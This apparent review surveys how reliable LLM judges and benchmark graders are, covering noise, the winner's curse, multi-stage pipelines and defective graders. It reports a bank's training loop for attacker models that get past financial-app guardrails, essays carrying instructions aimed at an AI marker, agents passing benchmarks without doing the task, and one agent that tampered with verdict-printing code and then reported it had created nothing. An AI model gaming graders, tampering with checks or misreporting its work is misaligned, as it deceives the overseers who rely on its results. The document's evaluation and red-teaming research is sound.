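Yorke found much more instability with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For each of 500 Arena-Hard prompts, it compared an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from o3-mini, in both orders, at temperature 0 and with a pinned version of the model (one the provider promises not to change). Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2 per cent of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) differed between any two runs. The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first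 two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved away.

The two models were closely matched, and each outcome combined two calls to the judge, which may explain why this rate is so much higher than Ayyagari's. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2 per cent of outcomes switched between a win and a loss. When a separate run had rated a pair as an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for clear wins and losses. This is a problem for a failure search, which often stops as soon as an input crosses the boundary between verdicts and so tends to find inputs where verdicts are least stable.

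Yorke's judge was much more repeatable when it gave a verdict without reasoning first, with reruns changing 2 to 7 per cent of outcomes. But under the standard criteria, the share of ties also rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent, so part of the added stability came from the judge making fewer distinctions.

### Silent model updates

A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its customers, and the change could shift verdicts substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, with a maximum mark of 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. These versions were released openly, so the results show how large the effect of an update can be but not how often silent updates happen.

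A tester can watch for updates by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of inputs. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 in May and August under a name that didn't fix the version. About 19 per cent of outcomes differed between the two months, no more than between runs on the same day, so there was no sign of an important update.

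### Sensitivity to the judge's prompt

Changing the judge's instructions changes some verdicts, but some would also change if the judge were rerun with the same instructions. Yorke therefore subtracts the share of outcomes that change on a rerun, averaged over the old and new instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9 per cent of outcomes. Reruns alone changed 21.2 per cent under the old instructions and 19.3 per cent under the new ones, so the new instructions accounted for only about 6.7 points. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6 per cent of outcomes, 28.2 points more than reruns did. Over 17 runs with eight sets of instructions, 26.4 per cent of outcomes never changed.

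When Sunkavalli paraphrased the judges' marking guide, their order from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). A tester who has to guess a deployed judge's prompt may therefore find failures that the real judge doesn't have, even if those failures repeat consistently under the guessed prompt.

### Repetition removes noise and leaves bias

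Suppose a judge's marks are wrong by b points on average and also vary from run to run with variance σ². The average of n marks then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Averaging repeated marks reduces only the variation between runs. In Sunkavalli's audit, the run-to-run variance was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three marks reduces to 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 189 points lower than people did on average, and more repeats wouldn't change that. The human marks came from practice websites and may not be reliable, but the AI judges' averages ranged from 30 points above them to 189 below, so the judges can't all be right.

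A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be poor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score each of 300 answers three times. All three scores were identical for 97.3 per cent of answers with one judge and 92.3 per cent with the other. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 and 0.340) and were too high by 23 and 9.5 points out of 100. Norman and colleagues tested a larger group of judges at temperature 0. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable, but the order of the answers strongly affected their verdicts.

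A search for failures looks for bias in the judge, whereas someone using the judge wants to remove both bias and noise. Repeating a query helps to separate bias from noise, because a wrong verdict that recurs is unlikely to be noise. A reference verdict is still needed to show that the recurring verdict is wrong.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a search tries 25 edited answers that are equally good. Each would get a 6 on average, but individual marks vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 25 will on average be 1.97 standard deviations, or about 0.98 points, above 6. The search therefore seems to have found an edit that raises the mark by almost a point, although none of the edits had any effect.

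| Candidates tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The illusory gain keeps growing slowly as more candidates are tried. For comparison, BITE's reported gains over 25 rounds were 1.35 to 2.01 points, and the run-to-run variation of its judges is unknown.

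If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When their true scores have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the expected share of the lead that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are both 0.5, the winner keeps half its lead. If the candidates are more alike, with s at 0.25 and e still at 0.5, it keeps only a fifth. Small edits to a single answer are likely to produce similar candidates, so the winner's curse should be worst in searches that change as little as possible.

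Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. If an unchanged bad answer has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in 25 submissions is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 per cent, so a search that made 25 useless edits would usually appear to succeed.

### How much of its lead a winner keeps

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, the program scores them on a small set of test questions, and the best version replaces the current one if it scores higher. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

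With 16 test questions, the winner of a round kept only 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead over the round's average, depending on the model and the task. The measurement errors also affected the final result. In a second experiment, whose plan was fixed in advance, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused questions when 16 questions were used, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

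GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, had the same problem. Hu and Tang started it from a program that was already good and gave it 16 questions for choosing the best version. It reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

Discarding every candidate that scores below the current best makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful, as they usually were in these loops after the first round. A change that makes things worse by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high, so it appears to be a moderate gain.

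The noise in these loops came largely from the choice of test questions, whereas in a search that submits one answer to a judge, it comes from variation between runs. Selection works the same way in both cases, but the exact percentages don't carry over to judges.

### Fresh scores and unchanged controls

The simplest remedy is to score the winning answer and the original again and compare only the new scores. If a tester submits each answer ten more times and the standard deviation is 0.5, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10), or 0.22 points. This takes 20 more queries, which nearly doubles a budget of 25.

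Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the search had not used. These 128 extra evaluations cost a tenth as much as the search. They removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as many reported gains.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, rechecking takes far fewer queries because only the apparent failures need it. Suppose 25 bad answers each have a 5 per cent chance of passing. On average 1.25 of them pass, and submitting each of these twice more takes 2.5 queries. A chance pass survives both checks only once in 400 times. Submitting all 25 answers three times and taking the majority would use 50 extra queries and still leave a 17 per cent chance of at least one false find. However, requiring three wrong verdicts in a row misses some real failures. An answer that passes 80 per cent of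 the time survives both rechecks only 64 per cent of the time.

A control shows how high a mark chance alone can produce. The tester submits the unchanged answer as many times as the search submitted edited ones and records the best mark. If 25 edits reached an 8 and 25 unchanged submissions also reached an 8, there is no evidence that the edits did anything. *Same Attack, Different Judge* uses a similar control for safety classifiers and judges. The control requires as many submissions as the search, but the tester can reuse it for many searches on the same answer.

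Both remedies fail if the service returns a stored answer when an input is repeated, because even a very unstable judge will then look perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues turned this caching off. Ayyagari suggests adding a different meaningless string to each request, although that changes the input slightly.

### Spending more queries during the search

Averaging several marks per answer reduces the noise in each score but leaves fewer queries for new candidates. Four marks per answer halve the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25. A budget of 25 queries then covers only six candidates, 19 fewer than with single marks. If all the candidates are equally good, the top scorer appears 0.32 points better than it is, compared with 0.98 when 25 candidates are marked once each. Averaging can also take a long time when the judge is slow. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-6 Astra agent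 in *Into the Unknown* to grade 135 AI-written research papers, averaging over four gradings. The grading took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper.

It is usually better to repeat the marking where it could change the decision. The difference between two single marks has a standard deviation of 0.71. After one mark each, an answer 2 points behind the leader is almost three standard deviations behind, so it is unlikely to be the better one, but an answer half a point behind could easily be better. The search can drop the answer that is 2 points behind and keep resubmitting the other two until one is clearly ahead or the budget runs out. Some prompt optimisers already treat this as a bandit problem. The winner still needs fresh marks, because the repeated marks helped to choose it.

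Another option is to accept a new candidate only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold. If the average edit changes the true score by μ, and the noise is independent between candidates, the best threshold for a single decision is

−μe² / s²

For example, if the average edit lowers the score by 0.25, e is 0.5, and s is 0.25, a search should ignore any gain of less than one point. In practice, the tester has to estimate these values from earlier runs.

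Thresholds didn't improve Hu and Tang's complete runs. With 16 questions, a threshold based on a pilot run ended 2.1 points below the rule of keeping anything that scored higher. Choosing the winner on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below it. Neither difference was statistically clear. A standard significance test did much worse on one task, losing 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another.

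One possible reason is that the simple rule is already stricter than it looks. If the current best candidate got a lucky score, later candidates have to beat that score, which acts as a hidden threshold. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The results suggest that a tester can use looser checks during the search and save the strict ones for the failures it reports.

### Correcting the estimate after the search

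Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN for searches over prompts or programs.

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a new set of test questions and split it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Give each candidate a weight that increases with its score on the scoring part.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
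5. Repeat with other splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions many times, which doesn't require running the search again.

Each split uses separate questions to choose and to evaluate a candidate, which removes most of the winner's curse. But the resulting estimate is closer to the average of the shortlist than to the winner's score. With the weights used in the main experiments, two candidates scoring 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 55 and 45 per cent. A tester who wants to know how bad the worst failure is would do better to score that failure again.

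The method also needs candidates that can be scored on many questions, so it could suit a search for general patterns, such as "triple spacing raises the reward", but not a search for a single answer that fools a judge. Because the shortlist is fixed, the uncertainty range doesn't cover what a second run of the search might have found.

### Tests that fail by chance in driving simulators

Engineers who test driving software have the same problem with simulators. On the same road and with the same software, a car may stay in its lane on one run and leave it on the next because of timing differences between the programs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) warns that a search using one simulator may evolve such unstable tests. A road on which the car failed by chance becomes a parent of the next generation, and the search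 keeps exploring similar roads.

Their program, MultiSim, runs every road on two simulators during the search. It looks for roads where the car does badly in both simulators and the two results are similar. A failure counts as valid if it also occurs in other simulators. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47 per cent for a search on one simulator. Combining the results of two separate searches reached 65 per cent, so much of the benefit came simply from using a second simulator. Running each road twice takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on so that the search could skip them.

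A simulator measures the driving software, so a second simulator checks the measurement. In a search for evaluator failures, the judge is the system under test, so the closer equivalents of a second simulator are a second source for the reference verdict and a second run of the same judge. Requiring a second judge to make the same mistake would discard every weakness that only the first judge has, and its owner may want to know about those weaknesses in particular.

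### When one wrong verdict is enough

A failure that disappears on a rerun can still matter if someone can submit the input repeatedly. A student usually submits an exam answer once, so a 5 per cent chance of an undeserved pass is a small problem. But someone who can keep sending the same message to a filter needs it to fail only once. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 400 independent attempts.

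For such an attacker, an input that makes the evaluator fail only occasionally is still a real failure. But the failure may not be specific to that input. If every bad answer has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the problem is the evaluator's general instability. The edited answer should therefore again be compared with the unchanged one. An edit that raises the chance of passing from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the number of attempts needed for a better-than-even chance of at least one pass from 14 to 4. Demonstrating that difference reliably takes about 72 submissions of each version.

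The two problems also need different fixes. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would reduce a 5 per cent error rate to 0.7 per cent, but it would raise an 80 per cent error rate to 90 per cent. Storing the first verdict stops people from getting a new one by resubmitting the same text, although changing a single word might be enough to get around this.

Testers can avoid arguing about what counts as a failure by reporting how often each input they find gets a wrong verdict, such as 4 times in 20 fresh submissions. Readers can then decide whether that rate matters for their use. A clean record offers only limited reassurance, because an input with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 correct verdicts in a row.

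## Searching pipelines with several stages

When a pipeline returns a wrong verdict, the mistake could have happened at any stage, whereas with a single model the tester knows where it happened. For example, a pipeline that passes or fails essays might use a filter to reject essays containing instructions aimed at the marker, a model to assess the rest, a parser to read the mark out of the assessment, and a grader to check that mark against the rubric. A worthless essay that contains such instructions passes only if the filter, the model and the grader all get it wrong.

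A good essay fails if any one stage wrongly rejects it. If those three stages each reject 5 per cent of the good essays they receive, the pipeline rejects 1 − 0.95³ of them, or about 14 per cent. Adding stages therefore lets fewer bad essays pass but rejects more good ones.

### How the error rates combine

Suppose the parser works correctly, but the filter misses 20 per cent of the worthless essays, the model overrates 30 per cent of those that reach it, and the grader approves 10 per cent of the overrated ones.

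| Stage | Essays received | Share it gets wrong | Essays that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Model | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Grader | 60 | 10% | 6 |

All three stages err on 0.6 per cent of the essays (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006), so a random search needs about 167 attempts to find one failure.

If an essay must fool every stage to make a pipeline fail, the pipeline's failure rate is the product of the stages' error rates, with each rate measured only on essays that fooled the earlier stages. Measuring each stage separately on ordinary essays may give quite different figures. For example, if the filter and the grader are the same language model with different prompts, an essay that fools one is more likely to fool the other. If 6 per cent of essays fool the filter, and the grader's error rate on those essays is 50 per cent rather than 10 per cent, the pipeline fails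 on 3 per cent of all essays instead of 0.6 per cent.

### What credit for each stage adds

If the search receives only the final verdict, it can't distinguish an essay the filter blocked from one that got as far as the grader. A tester who owns the pipeline can record where each attempt stopped and give partial credit. An essay might score 0 if the filter blocks it, 0.2 if it gets past the filter, 0.5 if the model also overrates it, and 1 if it passes the whole pipeline.

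Suppose an edit raises the share of essays that get past the filter from 20 to 40 per cent and changes nothing else. The rate of complete failures then rises from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. By the earlier formula for telling two acceptance rates apart, detecting this change takes about 3,900 attempts with each version using final verdicts, or about 80 using the filter's decisions.

Partial credit also helps a trained attacker, which learns only when the attempts in a group earn different rewards. Only 7 per cent of groups of 12 would contain a complete failure, but 93 per cent would contain at least one essay that got past the filter.

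The search can keep collecting the early credit without getting closer to complete failures. Suppose a milder kind of essay gets past the filter 80 per cent of the time, but the model overrates only 3 per cent of those. Complete failures fall from 0.6 to 0.24 per cent, while the average credit rises from 0.06 to 0.17. The search would then favour the milder essays even though they fool the pipeline less often. One remedy is to reduce the early credit once complete failures start to appear.

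### When an outage looks like a pass

A pipeline has many parts that can crash, time out or return nothing. Suppose the connection fails on 2 per cent of attempts, and the search program counts anything other than an explicit "fail" verdict as a pass. If 1,000 attempts include 6 real evaluator failures, the program will report those along with about 20 outages, so more than three-quarters of its finds will be false.

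Graders can contain the same mistake. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the graders of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 45 tasks with defective graders. In 35 of those, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

An outage is a real failure, and probably a serious one, if an input reliably causes it and the deployed pipeline also lets inputs through when a stage crashes. The tester therefore needs to record outages separately, like the "could not score" verdict described earlier, and check whether the same input causes them again.

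### The Commonwealth Bank's training loop

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia described a search designed around these problems. It trains an attacker model to get past the guardrails of language-model applications in financial services. In each round, a goal generator supplies four goals with criteria for success, and the attacker writes 12 attempts at each. A scorer rates how well the target application's response to each attempt complied with the policy, from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.25 counts as a violation. The search runs for 50 rounds, for a total of 2,400 attempts.

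The target, the scorer and the trainer are separate services. The trainer receives a finished batch of scores and doesn't call the other two. The bank can therefore change the scorer without changing the training code, which is useful because different targets need different scorers. For example, an LLM judge checks whether a reply broke a policy, while a fixed text match checks whether the target revealed its hidden instructions.

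If a target has an input filter, a blocked request gets a compliance score of 1, which gives the attacker no credit. A request that passes the filter and gets a reply can earn partial credit, even if the reply breaks no policy. The scorer also gives intermediate scores to replies that partly comply. But the specialist targets in the study check only the output, so the credit for passing a filter doesn't apply to them, and the study doesn't measure how much it would help.

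The reward is one minus the compliance score. The trainer converts it into a group-relative advantage, but divides by the standard deviation plus 0.1 instead of the standard deviation alone. Suppose half the rewards in a group are 0.10 and the other half 0.12. The usual formula gives advantages of −1 and +1, as if the difference were important. The modified formula gives about −0.09 and +0.09, so the attacker learns little from what may be noise in the scorer.

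Errors never count as successes. If the target returns an empty reply or the program can't read the scorer's output, the program provisionally gives the attempt a compliance score of 1, then removes it from the batch before training. Without the removal, the attacker would learn to avoid inputs just because the service was down when it tried them.

### Checking that the attack contains the required data

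One task tests a detector of personal data. The attacker receives a particular value, such as a phone number, and has to write a text that contains it but that the detector passes as ordinary. The easiest way to get a text past the detector is to leave the number out or change a digit, but then the detector has not missed the assigned value. The training loop therefore gives credit only if it finds that value in the text.

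A simple match can reject valid attempts that disguise the value but leave it recoverable. Liu and colleagues compared several other checks on 800 cases written by the attacker.

| Check | Missed a value that was present | Accepted a value that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Older language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
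| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

TypeSafe's Jev is a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text. It was about as accurate as Opus and typically took 0.18 seconds per case, compared with 3.6 seconds for Opus. For training, the last column of the table matters most, because accepting an absent value rewards the attacker for cheating, while rejecting a valid value only wastes an attempt.

### Violations of the wrong policy

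A scorer can also give credit for a real violation that has nothing to do with the goal. In the study's invented example, the attacker is supposed to get a chocolate cake recipe, but the target reveals someone's email address and phone number and gives no recipe. An attacker that got credit for this reply would learn the wrong way to get recipes.

Liu and colleagues picked out 274 recorded attempts that Opus 4.8 had scored as violations, but where its explanation suggested that the reply might have broken a different policy. One of the researchers read each case and confirmed that none had achieved the selected goal. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81 per cent.

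This looks less impressive given how strict Jev is in general. Across the wider set of recorded attempts, it rejected about a third of the violations that Opus had credited. If nearly all of those violations were genuine, then by the earlier Bayes calculation, passing Jev's check would multiply the odds that a find is real by about 3.6, but the check would also discard about a third of the real finds. The 274 cases may also have been unusually easy to reject, because Opus's explanations already showed what was wrong with them.

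Training a smaller model to imitate the scorer doesn't solve the problem. After training on Opus's labels, a model called Laya agreed with them 92 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, but it may also have learned Opus's mistakes. The researchers didn't test it on the 274 cases.

All the evidence comes from one company, and only one person reviewed the wrong credits. The researchers searched specifically for suspicious cases, so the count of 274 doesn't measure how common the problem is. They also didn't retrain the attacker with a different scorer, so nobody knows whether better scoring would have helped it find more real failures.

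### Planting defects to find the weak stage

A tester can measure each stage directly by planting defects and counting how many get through. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) did this for a system in which AI agents write software that checks proofs. Automatic solvers produce the proofs, which might show, for example, that a program has no bug of a certain kind. The checkers have machine-checked proofs of their own correctness. Ordinary tools are supposed to stop the agents from cutting corners, such as weakening the specification that the software has to meet.

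The test used 61 planted defects.

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error in translating a program for the solver | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden way to skip verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tampering with the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

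The system accepted 14 of the 61 defects, but the average of 23 per cent is misleading because all 14 were among the 17 aimed at the surrounding tools. It accepted none of the 44 false proofs and translation errors. Seven of the 14 were tests that checked nothing, and none of the tools screened for such tests.

The tampering with the printed verdict shows that a pipeline can fail even when its main check is right. In one case, the checker correctly rejected a proof, but the altered code printed that the proof had been verified, so anyone reading only that line would have seen a pass.

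The zeros after repair are weaker evidence than they appear, because Philipp reran the same list of defects that the repairs were written to stop. After a first repair to the printing code, two new variants of the attack got through until a further repair stopped them. Philipp had wanted AI agents to invent their own attacks, which might have found more gaps, but the agents' safety guardrails blocked or halted that plan. By then, one agent had tampered with the printing code, although it reported that it had created nothing.

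### Comparing the final result with a computed optimum

Working out how much each stage contributed to the result matters less when the final output already shows how far it is from correct. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, use this in LENS, a program that searches for inputs on which a language model manages a computer network badly. One target, LMTE, decides how to route traffic. Its stages include a language model and a step that turns the model's output into routes, but LENS treats the whole pipeline as one black box.

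For an input I, such as a table of how much traffic each pair of sites wants to exchange, LENS tries to maximise

Q_OPT(I) − Q_LLM(I)

where Q_OPT is the amount of traffic an optimal plan would carry and Q_LLM is the amount carried under the language model's plan. Ordinary optimisation software calculates the optimum, so the search needs no judge or human label. The gap also shows progress long before the model's plan becomes disastrous.

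LENS uses reinforcement learning to learn which edits widen the gap. After each edit, it moves the input to the nearest one that satisfies the operator's limits, so it doesn't waste time on impossible traffic. It also works out which parts of the input are responsible for the gap. If the gap is 10 and changing one traffic demand reduces it to 4 on average, that demand has an importance of 6. LENS holds the most important values constant and continues searching over the rest, so later edits don't undo earlier progress.

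LMTE had scored above 99.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary test data, but LENS found traffic for which LMTE's plan fell short of the optimum by 57.5 per cent of the network's total link capacity. When the search had to keep individual demands and total traffic within the range of the training data, the largest gap it found was about 15 per cent. That is still a serious weakness, though most of the larger gap came from traffic outside the training range.

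On a second task, choosing which jobs to run on a cluster of graphics processors, the largest gap in the test data was 4 units of work. LENS found a gap of more than 100 units, even though its inputs had to stay close to the training data.

The gap LENS found for LMTE within the normal range was 180 per cent larger than the best result from random search, hill climbing and a related method. These comparisons use the largest gap from five runs of each method, so a single run of LENS might do worse. LENS was also tested on a simpler routing method whose true worst case other software can calculate, and it eventually found a gap as large as that worst case.

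Few evaluators have a computed optimum to compare with. One could be computed for schedules, routes or packing plans, but not for essays.

### How many benchmark graders are defective

Graders for coding benchmarks and for benchmarks of agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) are usually pipelines too. They set up a computer environment, run the submitted work, and read the test results. In 2026, several groups automated the search for defects in these graders.

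*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran submissions with known verdicts through the graders of six benchmarks. These included correct solutions, empty submissions and near misses, such as a correct solution with one step removed.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defective | Share | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 | 39% | Can't reliably tell complete work from incomplete work |
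| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 | 34% | Gives full marks with part of the solution missing |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 | 33% | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 | 18% | Accepts damaged output |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | 72 | 14% | Changes its verdict on the same input |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 | 8% | Accepts damaged output |

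An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of the customer-service tasks, because the correct response was to leave the database unchanged and the grader checked nothing else. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected this agent but caught only about half of the near misses.

MCP-Atlas uses an LLM judge that is supposed to accept numbers within 5 per cent of the right answer. But on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4 per cent off, and on 40 tasks it accepted numbers that were 6 per cent off. The table counts only the 72 tasks on which the judge changed its verdict, so it leaves out some of the judge's errors.

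Empty submissions alone are too easy a test of a grader. The graders in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, rejected all 21 empty submissions and all 21 reports that came without the required files. In *Back to Basics* (2026), which tests agents on websites, the graders also rejected every empty attempt but accepted 6 of 182 near misses.

Another approach is to ask an agent to pass without doing the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found this was possible on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16 per cent. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports a count of 409 out of 1,860, or 22 per cent. Both papers report 3,632 successful attempts, so they probably counted the tasks differently.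 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an auditing program that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Reading a task's materials is cheaper than running attacks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and computer environment. They found 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Auditing 50 tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) flagged major problems in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks. The rate was 14.1 per cent for coding tasks and 20.6 per cent for agent tasks. These figures include unclear instructions and broken environments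 as well as bad graders, and people fully confirmed only 73 per cent of a sample of the major problems.

Testing a suspected failure by running it removes many of these doubts, but not every suspicion can be tested. On Agents' Last Exam, an auditing agent reported 723 possible defects, and 158 survived review by a second agent. Zhang and colleagues ran tests for 70 of these, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their setup. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had a confirmed defect and 62 had at least one that survived review.

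Audits also differ on whether graders are mostly too generous or too strict. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 described a grader that was too generous and 29 one that was too strict. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An agent-based review judged 27.4 per cent of them broken, and human engineers 34.1 per cent. The agents found tests that let incomplete work pass in only 4.1 per cent of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. More often, the tests required details that weren't in the instructions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked only failed attempts and found that 15.3 per cent of the fail verdicts were wrong.

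Both the benchmarks and the methods differ. Submitting incomplete work can reveal only graders that are too generous, while studying failed attempts mostly reveals graders that are too strict. An audit that uses only one of these methods will therefore underestimate the total share of defective graders.

Using more LLM judges to check a grader brings back the problem of shared errors. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents, asked three judges whether 285 attempts deserved to pass. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.74) when they could see the grader's verdict, but barely better than chance (kappa = 0.07) when they couldn't. Most of the apparent agreement had come from copying the grader, so an auditing model should give its verdict before it sees the grader's.

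## Measuring how often an evaluator fails, and repairing it

An audit can count the tasks whose grader has a defect, but it doesn't show how often a grader misjudges the work it ordinarily receives. A failure search doesn't show this either, because its success rate depends on the searcher as well as the system being tested.

### How the searcher changes the failure rate

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a program from September 2026 that tests chatbots and agents. One language model, the Challenger, writes the tests. The target responds, and another model, the Judge, decides whether the response is a failure. The program sorts tests into risk categories, 12 by default, and usually picks the next category by Thompson sampling, a bandit method. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, it draws a random number from the distribution

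Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.57 for a category with 3 failures in 5 tests, 0.5 for an untested one, and 0.14 for one with no failures in 5 tests. Most queries therefore go to categories that have already produced failures. In one run, 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass went to just two of the 12 categories, which would have received about 15 in an even split.

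The table shows failure rates for a single target, the chatbot Kimi K2.6.

| Challenger | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed prompts) | Seven models in turn | 0–5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0% |

Across all 49 pairs of seven models, the choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9 per cent of the variation and the choice of Judge for 5.6 per cent. Each pair ran only once, so the remaining 20.5 per cent mixes chance with the effects of particular pairings.

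More queries don't solve the problem. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average rate across the seven Judges rose only from 57.73 to 57.83 per cent between the 225th and 285th tests, but this stable figure is the rate at which GPT-5.5 finds failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment. The same warning applies to a search for a judge's failures, although CART's targets are not evaluators.

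### Weighting each failure by how common its input is

Importance sampling corrects for a search's preference for certain inputs. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the search submits it, and f(x) a quantity equal to 1 if the evaluator gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate after n queries is

(1/n) × Σ f(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i)

so a failure counts for little if the search submits that input far more often than users do.

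Suppose a search draws 100 inputs from a region that makes up 0.1 per cent of use, such as answers with a certain kind of padding, and 100 from everything else, sampling within each group in proportion to how often inputs occur in use. It finds 60 failures, all in that region.

| Inputs | Share of use | Share of queries | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 60 |
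| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 60/200, or 30 per cent. The estimate for ordinary use is 60 × 0.002/200, or 0.06 per cent. We can check this using only the inputs from the region. The evaluator fails on 60 of those 100 inputs, and 60 per cent of 0.1 per cent is also 0.06 per cent.

This estimate is less certain than it looks, because the failure rate is measured fairly well inside the region but poorly outside it, where nearly all ordinary use falls. The 100 inputs from outside the region produced no failures, but that result is compatible with a failure rate there of up to about 3 per cent. Each of those inputs has about 1,000 times the weight of an input from inside the region, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 0.06 to 1.06 per cent.

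The method also fails if the search never submits some inputs on which the evaluator is wrong, or if q(x) is unknown. An evolutionary program that generates new texts from earlier successes has no simple formula for the probability of submitting a particular text. If the search instead chooses between regions with fixed probabilities, as in the example, q(x) remains known.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

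*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines a search with an estimate of the failure rate. Its program needs only a pass-or-fail result for each input. It fits a Gaussian process surrogate to the results so far and uses it to pick three inputs per round.

1. The first is an input whose result the surrogate is least sure about, with a preference for inputs that are common in use.
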